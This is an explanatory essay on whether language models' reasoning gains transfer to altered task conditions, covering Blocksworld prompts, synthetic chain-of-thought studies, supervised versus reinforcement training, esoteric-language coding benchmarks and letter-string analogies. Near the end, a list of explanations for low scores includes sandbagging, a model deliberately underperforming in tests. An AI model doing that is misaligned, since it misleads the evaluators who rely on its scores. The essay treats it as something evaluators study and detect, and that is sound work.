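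The researchers wrote worked examples at several levels of generality. The most general, a "progression proof", gave the position of every block before and after each move and the reason the move was allowed. This format suits any planning problem. A narrower prompt demonstrated an algorithm that solves any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. A third prompt, for stacking, covered only problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. A still narrower version required the blocks to be stacked in alphabetical order.

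The stacking examples had 2 or 3 blocks, and the test stacks had 3 to 20. The table gives the accuracy of three leading models from 2023 and 2024 on 261 problems in which no blocks were stacked at the start.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| General examples, plans only | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
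| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Algorithm for all of Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The general algorithm gave GPT-4 86% of the gain from the stacking prompt and GPT-4-Turbo 84%, and it raised Claude 3 Opus's score by almost twice as much as the stacking prompt did. The table therefore doesn't support Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that only the most specific prompt comes near the full improvement. The general algorithm's examples started from existing stacks, so the models had to drop the dismantling stage and keep the building stage. That is modest but real transfer between kinds of problem. The progression proof barely changed GPT-4's score and lowered the other two models' scores. It explained why each move was legal but gave no method for choosing one.

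Accuracy fell steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew. Stechly and colleagues read this as a sign that the models matched patterns and did not learn the procedure. But GPT-4's average of 59.3% implies a good deal of transfer to larger problems. If the test had equally many stacks of each height, a model that solved only the three-block stacks would have scored about 6%, while one that placed each block correctly 95% of the time would have solved 86% of the three-block stacks, 36% of the twenty-block stacks and 57% overall. The average alone can't establish that GPT-4 made errors at this constant rate, but one would expect a similar average from a model that applied the right method imperfectly.

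Stechly and colleagues use another task to argue against this explanation. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify long bracketed expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. The model got all 118 possible steps right when it saw them separately, but its accuracy still collapsed on long expressions, so they rule out accumulated errors. This goes too far, because a step inside a long expression also requires the model to find the innermost bracket and copy everything else correctly. If the model failed to do that at just 2% of steps, it would get 44% of the 29-step expressions wrong.

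The paper's coin-flip task showed the best transfer to larger problems. With worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems with one to four people and stayed above 90% accuracy until there were 31. But the examples contributed little to this accuracy. Over the main test set of up to 28 people, the model scored 98.9% with correct examples, 96.8% with examples that contained errors, and 95.7% with only the phrase "Let's think step by step". The model could already track a coin and only had to be prompted to write out the steps.

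### Small models trained from scratch

A commercial model's training data is secret, so nobody can be certain which conditions are new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, on artificial strings of letters.

One operation moves each letter of a string 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in turn, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer. The model was always right on combinations it had trained on.

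The researchers then trained a model on three of the four possible combinations and tested it on the fourth, in which the first letter moves to the end twice. The model always got the intermediate string right but almost always got the final answer wrong, and its full solution was right 0.01% of the time. For APPLE, it would correctly write PPLEA and then shift the letters along the alphabet instead of moving the next letter to the end, because it had seen that continuation in training.

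When the model was trained on one order of the two operations and tested only on the reverse order, it got every answer right even though every chain of thought was wrong. This was possible because the two operations give the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways). Scoring only the answers would have suggested perfect transfer. With a third operation, for which order does matter, the answers were wrong too.

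Changes of length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings scored zero on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters so that its chain matched the length seen in training. Accuracy also fell when the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt. Some of that drop is hard to interpret, because deleting a letter from the string or changing the name of an operation can change the question.

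#### The case against generalising

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought works on or near the training data and breaks down under even moderate changes. They support this with a bound on the expected error. If the loss on any item lies between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

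where $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training items and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between training and test data, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound limits how bad performance can be when $\Delta$ is small. It does not predict failure when $\Delta$ is large. If a model trains on two-digit sums and takes a test on six-digit sums, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound exceeds $B$, which is the worst possible loss anyway. A model that had learned addition perfectly would satisfy it just as well as one that had learned nothing.

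The training data are a bigger difficulty. In the three combinations used for training, moving the first letter was always followed by shifting the alphabet. The rule "after a move, shift" was therefore correct throughout training, so the model did not have to learn to process the second instruction separately. This shortcut would fail if the training set included ten operations and most of their hundred combinations. Similarly, a model trained only on four-letter strings can fit its training data without treating length as variable. Accuracy on other lengths improved when Zhao and colleagues arranged the training text so that the effective lengths varied.

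Ordinary training text contains instructions in many combinations and lengths. To address the objection about scale, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their own data. Both models scored 100% on the trained combinations. On new combinations of known operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored zero on one-step problems and close to zero on three-step problems.

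So size alone does not prevent the failure. But these models answered at random before fine-tuning, so they learned what the tasks meant from the same narrow data, and the training may have taught them to always perform exactly two steps. They differ from a model that is given "shift each letter by 13, then do it again" in plain English and works it out from its general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may not capture natural language and that they can't measure how far a test lies from a commercial model's training data.

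The failures were also easy to repair. Adding a tiny share of examples from the new condition, about 0.015%, let a model learn it quickly. This fits their view that models depend on the data they have seen, but it also means that a model with a transfer ratio of zero may need very little new data to succeed. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, complains that researchers keep asking whether chain-of-thought is "really" reasoning, which he considers the least interesting question about it. For an evaluator, it is more useful to know how far a gain extends and how much new data extends it further.

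### Imitation and reward

Training can also change how far a skill transfers. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared two training methods on the same kind of problem. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained a model to reproduce worked solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. The other was reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers.

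Their title uses "counterfactual" in the causal sense. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and the input 3 gave 10. To work out what the input 5 would have given, the model must infer that the hidden number is 7 and then answer 12. This is a different skill from adding in base 9, but the comparison of training methods is still relevant to transfer.

They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, in three sizes, on short programs built from if-else branches. The tests included longer programs of the same type, programs with three hidden numbers, and programs with while loops, which never appeared in training. The table gives the gain over the untrained model in percentage points, counting only completely correct answers. Transfer ratios are in brackets.

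| Model size and training | Short if-else (trained) | Longer if-else | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, supervised | 39.1 | 19.2 (0.49) | 13.3 (0.34) | 1.6 (0.04) |
| 1.5 billion, reinforcement | 14.9 | 26.8 (1.80) | 17.8 (1.19) | 3.4 (0.23) |
| 3 billion, supervised | 41.4 | 18.0 (0.43) | 10.5 (0.25) | −0.5 (−0.01) |
| 3 billion, reinforcement | 43.4 | 22.6 (0.52) | 24.8 (0.57) | 7.8 (0.18) |
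| 7 billion, supervised | 45.1 | 13.5 (0.30) | 5.4 (0.12) | −1.2 (−0.03) |
| 7 billion, reinforcement | 53.9 | 30.1 (0.56) | 18.4 (0.34) | 4.8 (0.09) |

Supervised training added about 40 points on the trained task, and part of that gain carried over to longer programs and to programs with more hidden numbers. The paper's summary that accuracy fell outside the trained task is therefore too negative. The gain did disappear on while-loop problems. The teacher model could solve 63% of these, but training on its worked solutions to if-else problems did not transfer that ability.

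Reinforcement learning transferred better than supervised training in every comparison. The smallest model's ratio of 1.80 is misleading because its gain on the trained task was small. The results for the two larger models are more reliable because reinforcement learning also matched or beat supervised training on the trained task. Even so, the best of these models solved only 10.5% of the while-loop problems.

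The test least like the training tasks used word problems. In one, a bill for six catering trays includes an unstated fee per tray, and the model has to work out the fee from the total before pricing eleven trays. Reinforcement learning on code improved accuracy on these problems at all three model sizes, while supervised training did not.

Vashishtha and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, grade the written reasoning. On unfamiliar programs, the supervised models often abandoned the strategy of first inferring the hidden number and then changing the input. Some assumed an arbitrary value for the number, and others tried every possibility. The models trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept to the strategy but made mistakes carrying it out, especially with loops. This supports the idea that these models had learned a general method, though the grading instructions favoured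 that method, so a sensible search would score lower.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer to altered rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* reported large performance drops on false premises, but its models had trained on ordinary maths. The if-else programs required the same inference from the observed output as the catering problem.

### Evidence of positive transfer

Transfer would be convincing if the gain in the unshown condition were clearly above zero, larger than the gain from examples of the familiar task in the same layout, and accompanied by correct steps as well as correct answers. For larger items, accuracy should fall no faster than the error rate per step predicts.

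Hu and colleagues report the strongest result for larger items. They fine-tuned models on decimal sums in their rule-following format, which includes the program for column addition in the input. After training on only 100 sums of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 solved more than 95% of 12-digit sums, which corresponds to at least 99.6% accuracy per column. Meta's Llama-2-7B reached 91.1% on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% when it was trained on the working without the rules. The choice of rule was never wrong, and the remaining errors were mostly slips in basic operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one.

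Studies from 2026 suggest that the mix of training problems affects this kind of transfer. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained on an artificial task received rewards only for correct final answers on problems of at most four steps, and it went on to solve problems of up to 11 steps. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a collection of over 23 million logical statements with proofs and tested models on statements that needed longer proofs than any in training. Models that wrote out their reasoning generalised well on broad, shallow sets of problems but did worse on narrow, deep sets than models that gave only the answer. Their theory suggests that long chains of reasoning expose a weakness in handling long texts.

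None of these experiments moves a model from one altered rule to another, such as from base 9 to base 11. Hu and colleagues' method would make such a test easy to run. A program for column addition in base 9 differs from the decimal one only in the number at which a column carries. One could change that number in the program given to a model fine-tuned on decimal sums and see whether the model follows the changed program or still adds in decimal.

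## Tools, feedback and larger budgets

A prompt changes only the text a model starts from, while a harness can also run the model's programs, show it the errors, keep its files and let it try again. Some gaps that remained with every prompt have nearly disappeared with a different harness. The clearest recent example is programming in deliberately strange languages.

### Five languages and five strategies

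*EsoLang-Bench*, first published in March 2026, consists of 80 short programming problems, such as adding two integers or checking whether brackets balance. Models must solve each one in five esoteric languages:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract 1.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters, and execution can move through them in four directions.
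- Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs are plays whose characters change each other's values through dialogue.

Any problem that can be solved in Python can also be solved in each of the five languages, but code in them is rare. In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub had about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

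The languages differ from Python in much more than one rule, so they are not a clean altered condition. A sum that takes one line in Python can take thousands of characters in Brainfuck. The gap therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and the extra work of writing the program.

The gap is enormous. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python, and two other models missed one each. In the esoteric languages, the best of the five models tested reached 11.2%, using the best of five strategies:

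- **Zero-shot.** The model reads a description of the language and the problem, and writes one program.
- **Few-shot.** The prompt adds three solved problems in the same language.
- **Self-scaffolding.** Software runs the program and returns the results, and the model revises its code.
- **Textual self-scaffolding.** A separate critic reads the results and gives the model advice in words, without writing code.
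- **ReAct.** A planner outlines the algorithm, an editor translates it into the language and a critic comments on failures.

The last three strategies allow a model to revise its first program up to five times. The feedback includes the input, expected output and actual output for all six tests. These same tests determine the score, and a program has to pass all six.

The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy in per cent. One problem is worth 1.25 points.

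| Language | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Self-scaffolding | Textual self-scaffolding | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

No model solved anything beyond the 20 easiest problems with any strategy. Direct feedback from the interpreter helped GPT-5.4 most, and adding the critic brought no further improvement.

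The paper reports that three examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but its results table implies a smaller gain. Across all languages, the models solved 26 of 2,000 cases with the zero-shot prompt and 31 with the few-shot prompt, a gain of 0.25 points. In Pyth, by contrast, adding correct solutions to the prompt had raised accuracy by 14 points. Extra attempts didn't help much either. In a separate run, GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of the Befunge-98 problems at least once in eight zero-shot attempts, the same share as in one attempt with examples.

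The main text says that the examples in the prompts revealed no solutions to test problems, but an appendix says that they were problems from the test itself. In Whitespace, they included the program that prints "Hello World". If the appendix is right, these scores look stranger, because a model could have earned a point by copying a program from its prompt and none of the five did.

This suggests that the models' zero scores in Whitespace had little to do with programming ability. The researchers checked that the models' tokens can represent the necessary spaces and tabs, but the models kept adding visible text, such as formatting marks, even when told not to. *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the failure to scarce training data and the lack of a commercial reason to train on the language. But Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), and the models scored best in Befunge-98.

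The researchers also argue that the documentation was sufficient, because one of them used it to write working solutions to most of the problems. However, that researcher could run the interpreter while working, unlike the models in the zero-shot and few-shot conditions.

### The same problems with a workspace

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems to coding agents. A coding agent is a model inside software that lets it edit files and run commands, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Sharma and Chopra had also built the original benchmark.

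The agents worked through all 80 problems in order. They could run their programs on inputs they made up as often as they liked, but they had only three submissions per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
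| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Two further sessions for each agent and language gave nearly the same counts, never more than two problems apart.

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting, "xhigh". In the four languages common to both studies, it solved 6 of 320 problems zero-shot, 16 with self-scaffolding and 319 as an agent. The studies used the same problems and the same pass mark of six tests, but different limits.

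| | Self-scaffolding | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Programs scored per problem | Up to 6 | Up to 3 |
| Feedback on a scored program | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs | How many tests it passed |
| Trial runs on the model's own inputs | None | Unlimited |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per reply | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Work on earlier problems | Not available | Files stay in the workspace |
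| Other software | None | Command line, Python and other languages |

The agent study had more generous conditions than the benchmark, except that the benchmark scored more programs and revealed the expected outputs. The language notes also differed. The agents' notes on Shakespeare warn that the line "You are 72." is invalid, but a sample solution in *EsoLang-Bench* uses that line. Some of the rise in Shakespeare scores may therefore come from better instructions.

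The comparison shows that the earlier scores badly understated what GPT-5.4 could do with ordinary programming tools, though it can't attribute the whole improvement to one feature of the harness. Sharma and colleagues didn't test Python in the new set-up, but GPT-5.4 had already scored 100% in Python with a plain prompt. Unless the tools lowered that score, the gap with Python fell from at least 97.5 points to about 1 in Brainfuck and to zero in the other three languages.

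The same change helped Kimi K2.5, the only other model in both studies, much less. The number of problems it solved rose from 0 to 4 in Brainfuck and from 1 to 2 in Shakespeare, although it rose from 0 to 25 in Whitespace. This comparison is less certain because the agent study's settings list the model as "kimi-k2-thinking".

Swapping one agent product for another made little difference. When Sharma and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenCode, it solved two fewer of the 80 problems in each of the two languages they tried. Both products let the agent edit files, run code and keep its work, which were the functions that mattered in this task.

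### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, rather than writing that code directly. They used this method, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming, without any instruction in the prompt to do so.

In Brainfuck, every command acts on the pointer's current cell. Emptying cell 7 from cell 3 takes `>>>>[-]`, which is four moves to the right and a loop that subtracts 1 until the cell holds 0. From cell 9, the same operation needs two moves to the left. Anyone writing by hand has to track the pointer throughout the program, and one wrong move makes later commands act on the wrong cells. A Python function, called as `clear(7)`, can track the pointer and write the right number of moves.

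Claude Opus 4.6 started using this method on the fourth problem, adding two integers. Brainfuck reads a number as separate characters and a cell holds only values from 0 to 255, so larger sums need digit-by-digit arithmetic. Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-character program, which passed. It reused the generator's functions on later problems.

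To test how much this mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 then solved 29 problems, down from 79, and Opus solved 27, down from 64. Python itself wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 in Rust.

GPT-5.4 solved 2 Brainfuck problems with a plain prompt, 5 with self-scaffolding, 29 as an agent writing Brainfuck directly and 79 as an agent free to write generators. The last increase is the largest, but its size is somewhat uncertain because the researchers also removed the agents' access to the command line to prevent the use of generators, which may have made testing harder.

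A generator removes most of the bookkeeping, but the model still has to know Brainfuck to write a generator that produces correct commands. GPT-5.4 therefore probably failed on the 50 problems that separate the last two scores because the programs were long and fragile, not because it didn't understand the language. This also weakens an argument in *EsoLang-Bench*, which cites AI successes in Olympiad mathematics as evidence that difficulty alone can't explain the collapse, because a hard proof is difficult in a different way from a program with thousands of pointer moves.

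The Whitespace results support the same reading. Before its first problem in this language, Opus wrote an 84-line translator with readable names for the instructions and let that program print the spaces and tabs. Even Haiku, the weakest of the Claude models, solved 65 Whitespace problems. Every model had earlier scored zero in the language, largely because of the output format.

### Advice, working code and more attempts

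Sharma and colleagues tested whether weaker agents lacked only the idea of writing a generator by putting a summary of the successful strategy in the prompt. In another condition, they also added a small library of working Python code that could assign memory cells, do decimal arithmetic and print numbers, but contained no solutions to test problems. The table shows problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Language | Original | With advice | With advice and library |
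|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped, but the library raised Sonnet to Opus's level in Brainfuck and above it in Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle-ranking agents could not build the tools the strategy needed but could use them once they had them. The library also supplied a good part of the solutions, since many of the problems involve reading and printing numbers, which is one of the hardest things to do in Brainfuck. Sonnet's score of 64 therefore reflects both its own ability and code distilled from stronger agents.

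Haiku had the same advice and the same library, but it hardly improved. When the researchers varied the number of trial runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout. Opus also used fewer output tokens than Sonnet to solve the first 20 problems in each language, because its early work on reusable functions reduced the tokens it needed for later problems.

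If more attempts don't improve a weak model's results, that doesn't show the original budget was large enough for stronger models. A small budget can also hide the difference between models.

### When the answer is too long to write out

A 2025 dispute raised a similar question about answers written as programs. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models increasingly large puzzles and found that accuracy eventually fell to zero. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and a puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

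Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the longest lists of moves did not fit within the models' output limits, so the test would count a lack of space as a failure of reasoning. In preliminary trials, models did well when he asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks.

Output limits can explain failures only on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. A puzzle with 10 disks takes 1,023 moves, and one with 15 takes 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 10,000 tokens for 10 disks and over 300,000 for 15. A limit of 64,000 tokens could therefore explain a failure with 15 disks but not with 10. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that models reasoned less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had tokens left.

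The program is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may recall the code. Success shows that the model can supply the method, but not that it could follow the method through a thousand moves without an error. The Brainfuck generators are more impressive in this respect, because the agents had to build and debug them for dozens of different problems.

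### Altered alphabets and the counting explanation

The dispute over letter-string analogies is closer to the altered tasks of Wu and colleagues. In a typical problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the task is to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with its successor. In the altered condition, the prompt gives an invented order of the alphabet, and "successor" means the next letter in that order.

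In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average student on most problems with the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, modified the problems, for instance by moving the last letter two places instead of one. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps. In early 2024, Lewis and Mitchell found a similar drop with altered alphabets in a paper they later expanded.

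In the fuller version of their study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed fairly steady across the alphabets, but the models' fell sharply, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% of these problems right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. On the most complex problems, people and models both did poorly with every alphabet.

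In reply to the first papers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models were struggling with counting. One of their invented alphabets begins "x y l k w b f z t". If the rule is to replace the last letter with the one two places later in the alphabet, "k w b f" becomes "k w b t". To find that rule, a model has to count the distance between letters in an unfamiliar list. Language models are known to count badly, so their failures could be weak evidence about whether they can reason by analogy.

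They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code mainly to look up each letter's position. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of human participants, while GPT-4 without code did much worse. The published error counts imply that the version with code solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two. With so few problems, the comparison with humans could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

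In the experiment, GPT-4 without code had to give only the answer. With code, it could also reason in writing at any length, and it usually did. The experiment didn't test GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from code and how much from step-by-step reasoning.

One detail does support the counting explanation. Of ten problems that extended a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 solved only the one where it used code to measure the step.

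Lewis and Mitchell's later results are evidence that trouble with counting doesn't fully explain the models' failures. In comprehension checks, the models were generally accurate at naming the letter just before or after a given letter in the invented alphabet. The simplest analogies use the same relation, and finding the next letter in a printed list doesn't require counting. The models could find adjacent letters in isolation and still fail the analogy, though an analogy involves several such steps and each check involves only one.

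Another of their tasks uses a grid of digits with one missing cell, and no alphabet. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7% when the blank could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right, while people did about as well as before, or slightly better. GPT-4 correctly named the position of the blank in all nine of its comprehension checks, so it hadn't simply misread the grid. Trouble with counting is an unlikely cause. More plausibly, a blank at the end lets the model answer by continuing the text, which is what it was trained to do.

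Lewis and Mitchell did not try step-by-step prompts, because they wanted to test the original claim about simple prompts. Their result stands for GPT-4 under those prompts. Webb and colleagues show that the same model could find many of the altered rules in a better set-up, so the low score was partly due to the original set-up. Both studies used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024, so they don't show how a 2026 model would do.

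### The same ability or a way around it?

One view is that tools let a model succeed without using the ability being tested. The best agents solved most of the Brainfuck problems by using Python, their strongest language, and their scores fell by more than half when they couldn't use it. Webb and colleagues concede that people don't solve analogies by writing code to find letters in a list. If the aim is to test whether a model has a flexible, human-like grasp of a task, a high score with tools can hide the weakness that the altered condition was meant to expose.

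The opposing view is that using tools well is part of the ability. Human programmers rarely write machine code by hand, and we don't take that as evidence that they can't program. Access to tools was also not enough to do well. Haiku and GPT-5.4 had the same interpreters and were equally free to write generators, but Haiku solved 4 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 79. That difference is largely due to the models, although they also ran in different products.

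Success with a tool is weaker evidence that a model can apply an altered rule if the tool already implements that rule. In Python, `int("25", 9)` reads 25 as a base-9 number and returns 23. A model that uses it to add in base 9 has to notice the base and convert the total back, but it never has to carry at nine. A perfect score would show that the model understood the instruction, but almost nothing about whether it can do the column addition. Python has no built-in command for writing Brainfuck, so the agents had to put the rules of the language into the generator themselves. Their success is good evidence that they understood those rules.

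The agents may have understood Brainfuck's rules from training rather than from the notes in the prompt, since it is the best known of the five languages. An altered version, with the meanings of `+` and `-` swapped in both the notes and the interpreter, would settle this. It would show whether the agents' generators follow the new rule from the start, are corrected after an error, or keep producing ordinary Brainfuck.

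The letter-string case falls between these two. Code gave GPT-4 the positions of the letters, but the model still had to do the core of the analogy, which was to identify that the last letter had moved by two and apply the same change elsewhere. The objection that code bypasses the ability being tested is therefore weaker here than for base-9 sums.

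## What a remaining gap can and cannot show

A low score is much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than a high score is that it can. If a model still does worse in base 9 than in base 10 after an evaluator has tried step-by-step prompts, worked examples and tools, the remaining gap does not prove that the model can't add properly in base 9.

### The lower-bound argument

Let $A(s)$ be a model's accuracy in the altered condition under set-up $s$, which covers the prompt, the examples, the harness and any further training. Let $A_{\text{best}}$ be the highest accuracy that any acceptable set-up would produce. Nobody can try them all. If $T$ is the collection that the evaluator did try, then

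$$A_{\text{best}} \ge \max_{s \in T} A(s).$$

Trying another set-up can raise the model's best score across set-ups but never lower it. A high score therefore shows that the model can do the task under that set-up, even if it does badly under others, but a low score shows only that one set-up didn't work.

The inequality also limits how large the gap can be when each condition gets its best set-up. Default accuracy can't exceed 100%, so that gap is at most 100% minus the best altered score. GPT-4 solved 88.4% of base-9 sums with 16 worked examples, so the gap there is at most about 12 points. The results don't set a minimum, because a better prompt might have closed the rest of the gap.

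A low score puts an upper bound on a model's accuracy, but only for the set-up that produced it. If a model solves none of 80 problems, its true accuracy in that set-up is below 3.7% with 95% confidence, because a model with 3.7% accuracy would fail all 80 about one time in 20. GPT-5.4 solved none of the 80 Whitespace problems under any of five strategies, but it solved all 80 when it worked as a coding agent.

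High scores can also mislead, through lucky guesses or answers that leaked into the training data. Wu and colleagues describe a subtler case from their logic task, in which they reworded premises to violate common sense. If a model has memorised a problem about dogs and the altered version replaces "dogs" with "headphones", the model could swap the word back and recall the stored answer without reasoning from the strange premises. Wu and colleagues banned the equivalent shortcut in their drawing task, a single command that turns the picture, but they found no good way to ban word-swapping in the logic task. They think it may partly explain the high scores on the altered logic problems.

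Luck also inflates the best score when many prompts are tested. If 50 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50% and each gets 100 questions, the top one will typically score about 61%. The winning prompt's score can serve as a lower bound only if it is measured again on new questions.

We can learn even less from failure on a single question than from failure under a single set-up. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty parsing of the answer as other possible causes, and calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". It uses "capability" only for a stable pattern across groups of similar questions.

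Repeated failures can still build a case. Let $m$ be the probability that every method the evaluator tried would miss the ability if the model had it. If failure is certain when the ability is absent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{all fail})}{P(\text{present} \mid \text{all fail})} = \frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})} \times \frac{1}{m}.$$

Suppose each method finds an existing ability 60% of the time. Five independent methods would all miss it about 1% of the time, so five failures would multiply the odds that the ability is absent by about 100. Five rewordings of one prompt tend to fail together. If they always did, the chance of all five missing an existing ability would be 40%, and the odds would rise only by a factor of 2.5. Variety among the methods therefore matters more than their number, as does knowing how often each one misses.

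### Seven explanations and their predictions

At least seven things could keep a base-9 score low:

- **The rule is unclear to the model.** It may take base 9 to include the digit 9.
- **The altered task is harder in itself,** whatever the model's training.
- **Errors accumulate.** Each column is fairly reliable, but a long sum has many columns.
- **The default rule intrudes.** The model can carry at nine but sometimes writes the familiar decimal digit.
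- **Knowledge is missing.** The model never learned that 5+8 is 14 in base 9 and can't work it out.
- **Elicitation is poor.** The prompt, the answer format or a limit on length prevents the model from using a skill it has.
- **The underperformance is deliberate.** The model, or the company that trained it, holds scores down in tests. Evaluators call this sandbagging.

Each explanation makes different predictions about what happens when the evaluator adds something to the test. The table sets out rough expectations.

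| Explanation | Comprehension check | Written steps | Worked examples | Tools | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule unclear | Fails | Little gain | Large gain once the rule is clear | Little gain without feedback | Fast gain |
| Harder task | Passes | Same gain as on an equally hard familiar task | Same gain as on an equally hard familiar task | Large gain if the tool does the hard part | As slow as on an equally hard familiar task |
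| Accumulating errors | Passes | Gain that shrinks as items get longer | Steps become more reliable | Large gain if the tool does the steps | Steps become more reliable |
| Pull of the default | Passes | Mixed results; wrong answers fit the default rule | Gradual gain | Large gain if the tool applies the new rule | Fast gain, possibly with a loss in the default condition |
| Missing knowledge | May pass | Little gain | Gain mostly on what the examples cover | Large gain if the tool supplies the knowledge | Slow gain that needs broad data |
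| Poor elicitation | May fail for the same reason as the task | Large gain if the model lacked room to work | Sudden gain from one or two | Large gain if feedback exposes the fault | Fast gain from little data |
| Deliberate underperformance | Pass or fail | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Sudden gain from a few good demonstrations |

No single column separates all seven rows, and several causes can operate at once. For instance, a fast gain from training fits an unclear rule, a strong default, poor elicitation and sandbagging. The columns are more informative together. GPT-4's jump in base 8 after one worked example looks like poor elicitation, while its gradual climb in base 9 fits either intrusions from decimal or missing knowledge.

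The wrong answers could show whether the gap comes from intrusions of decimal arithmetic or from missing knowledge. Intrusions would leave decimal digits in the answers, while missing knowledge should produce more scattered errors. Wu and colleagues released their models' responses, so anyone can count the errors of each kind.
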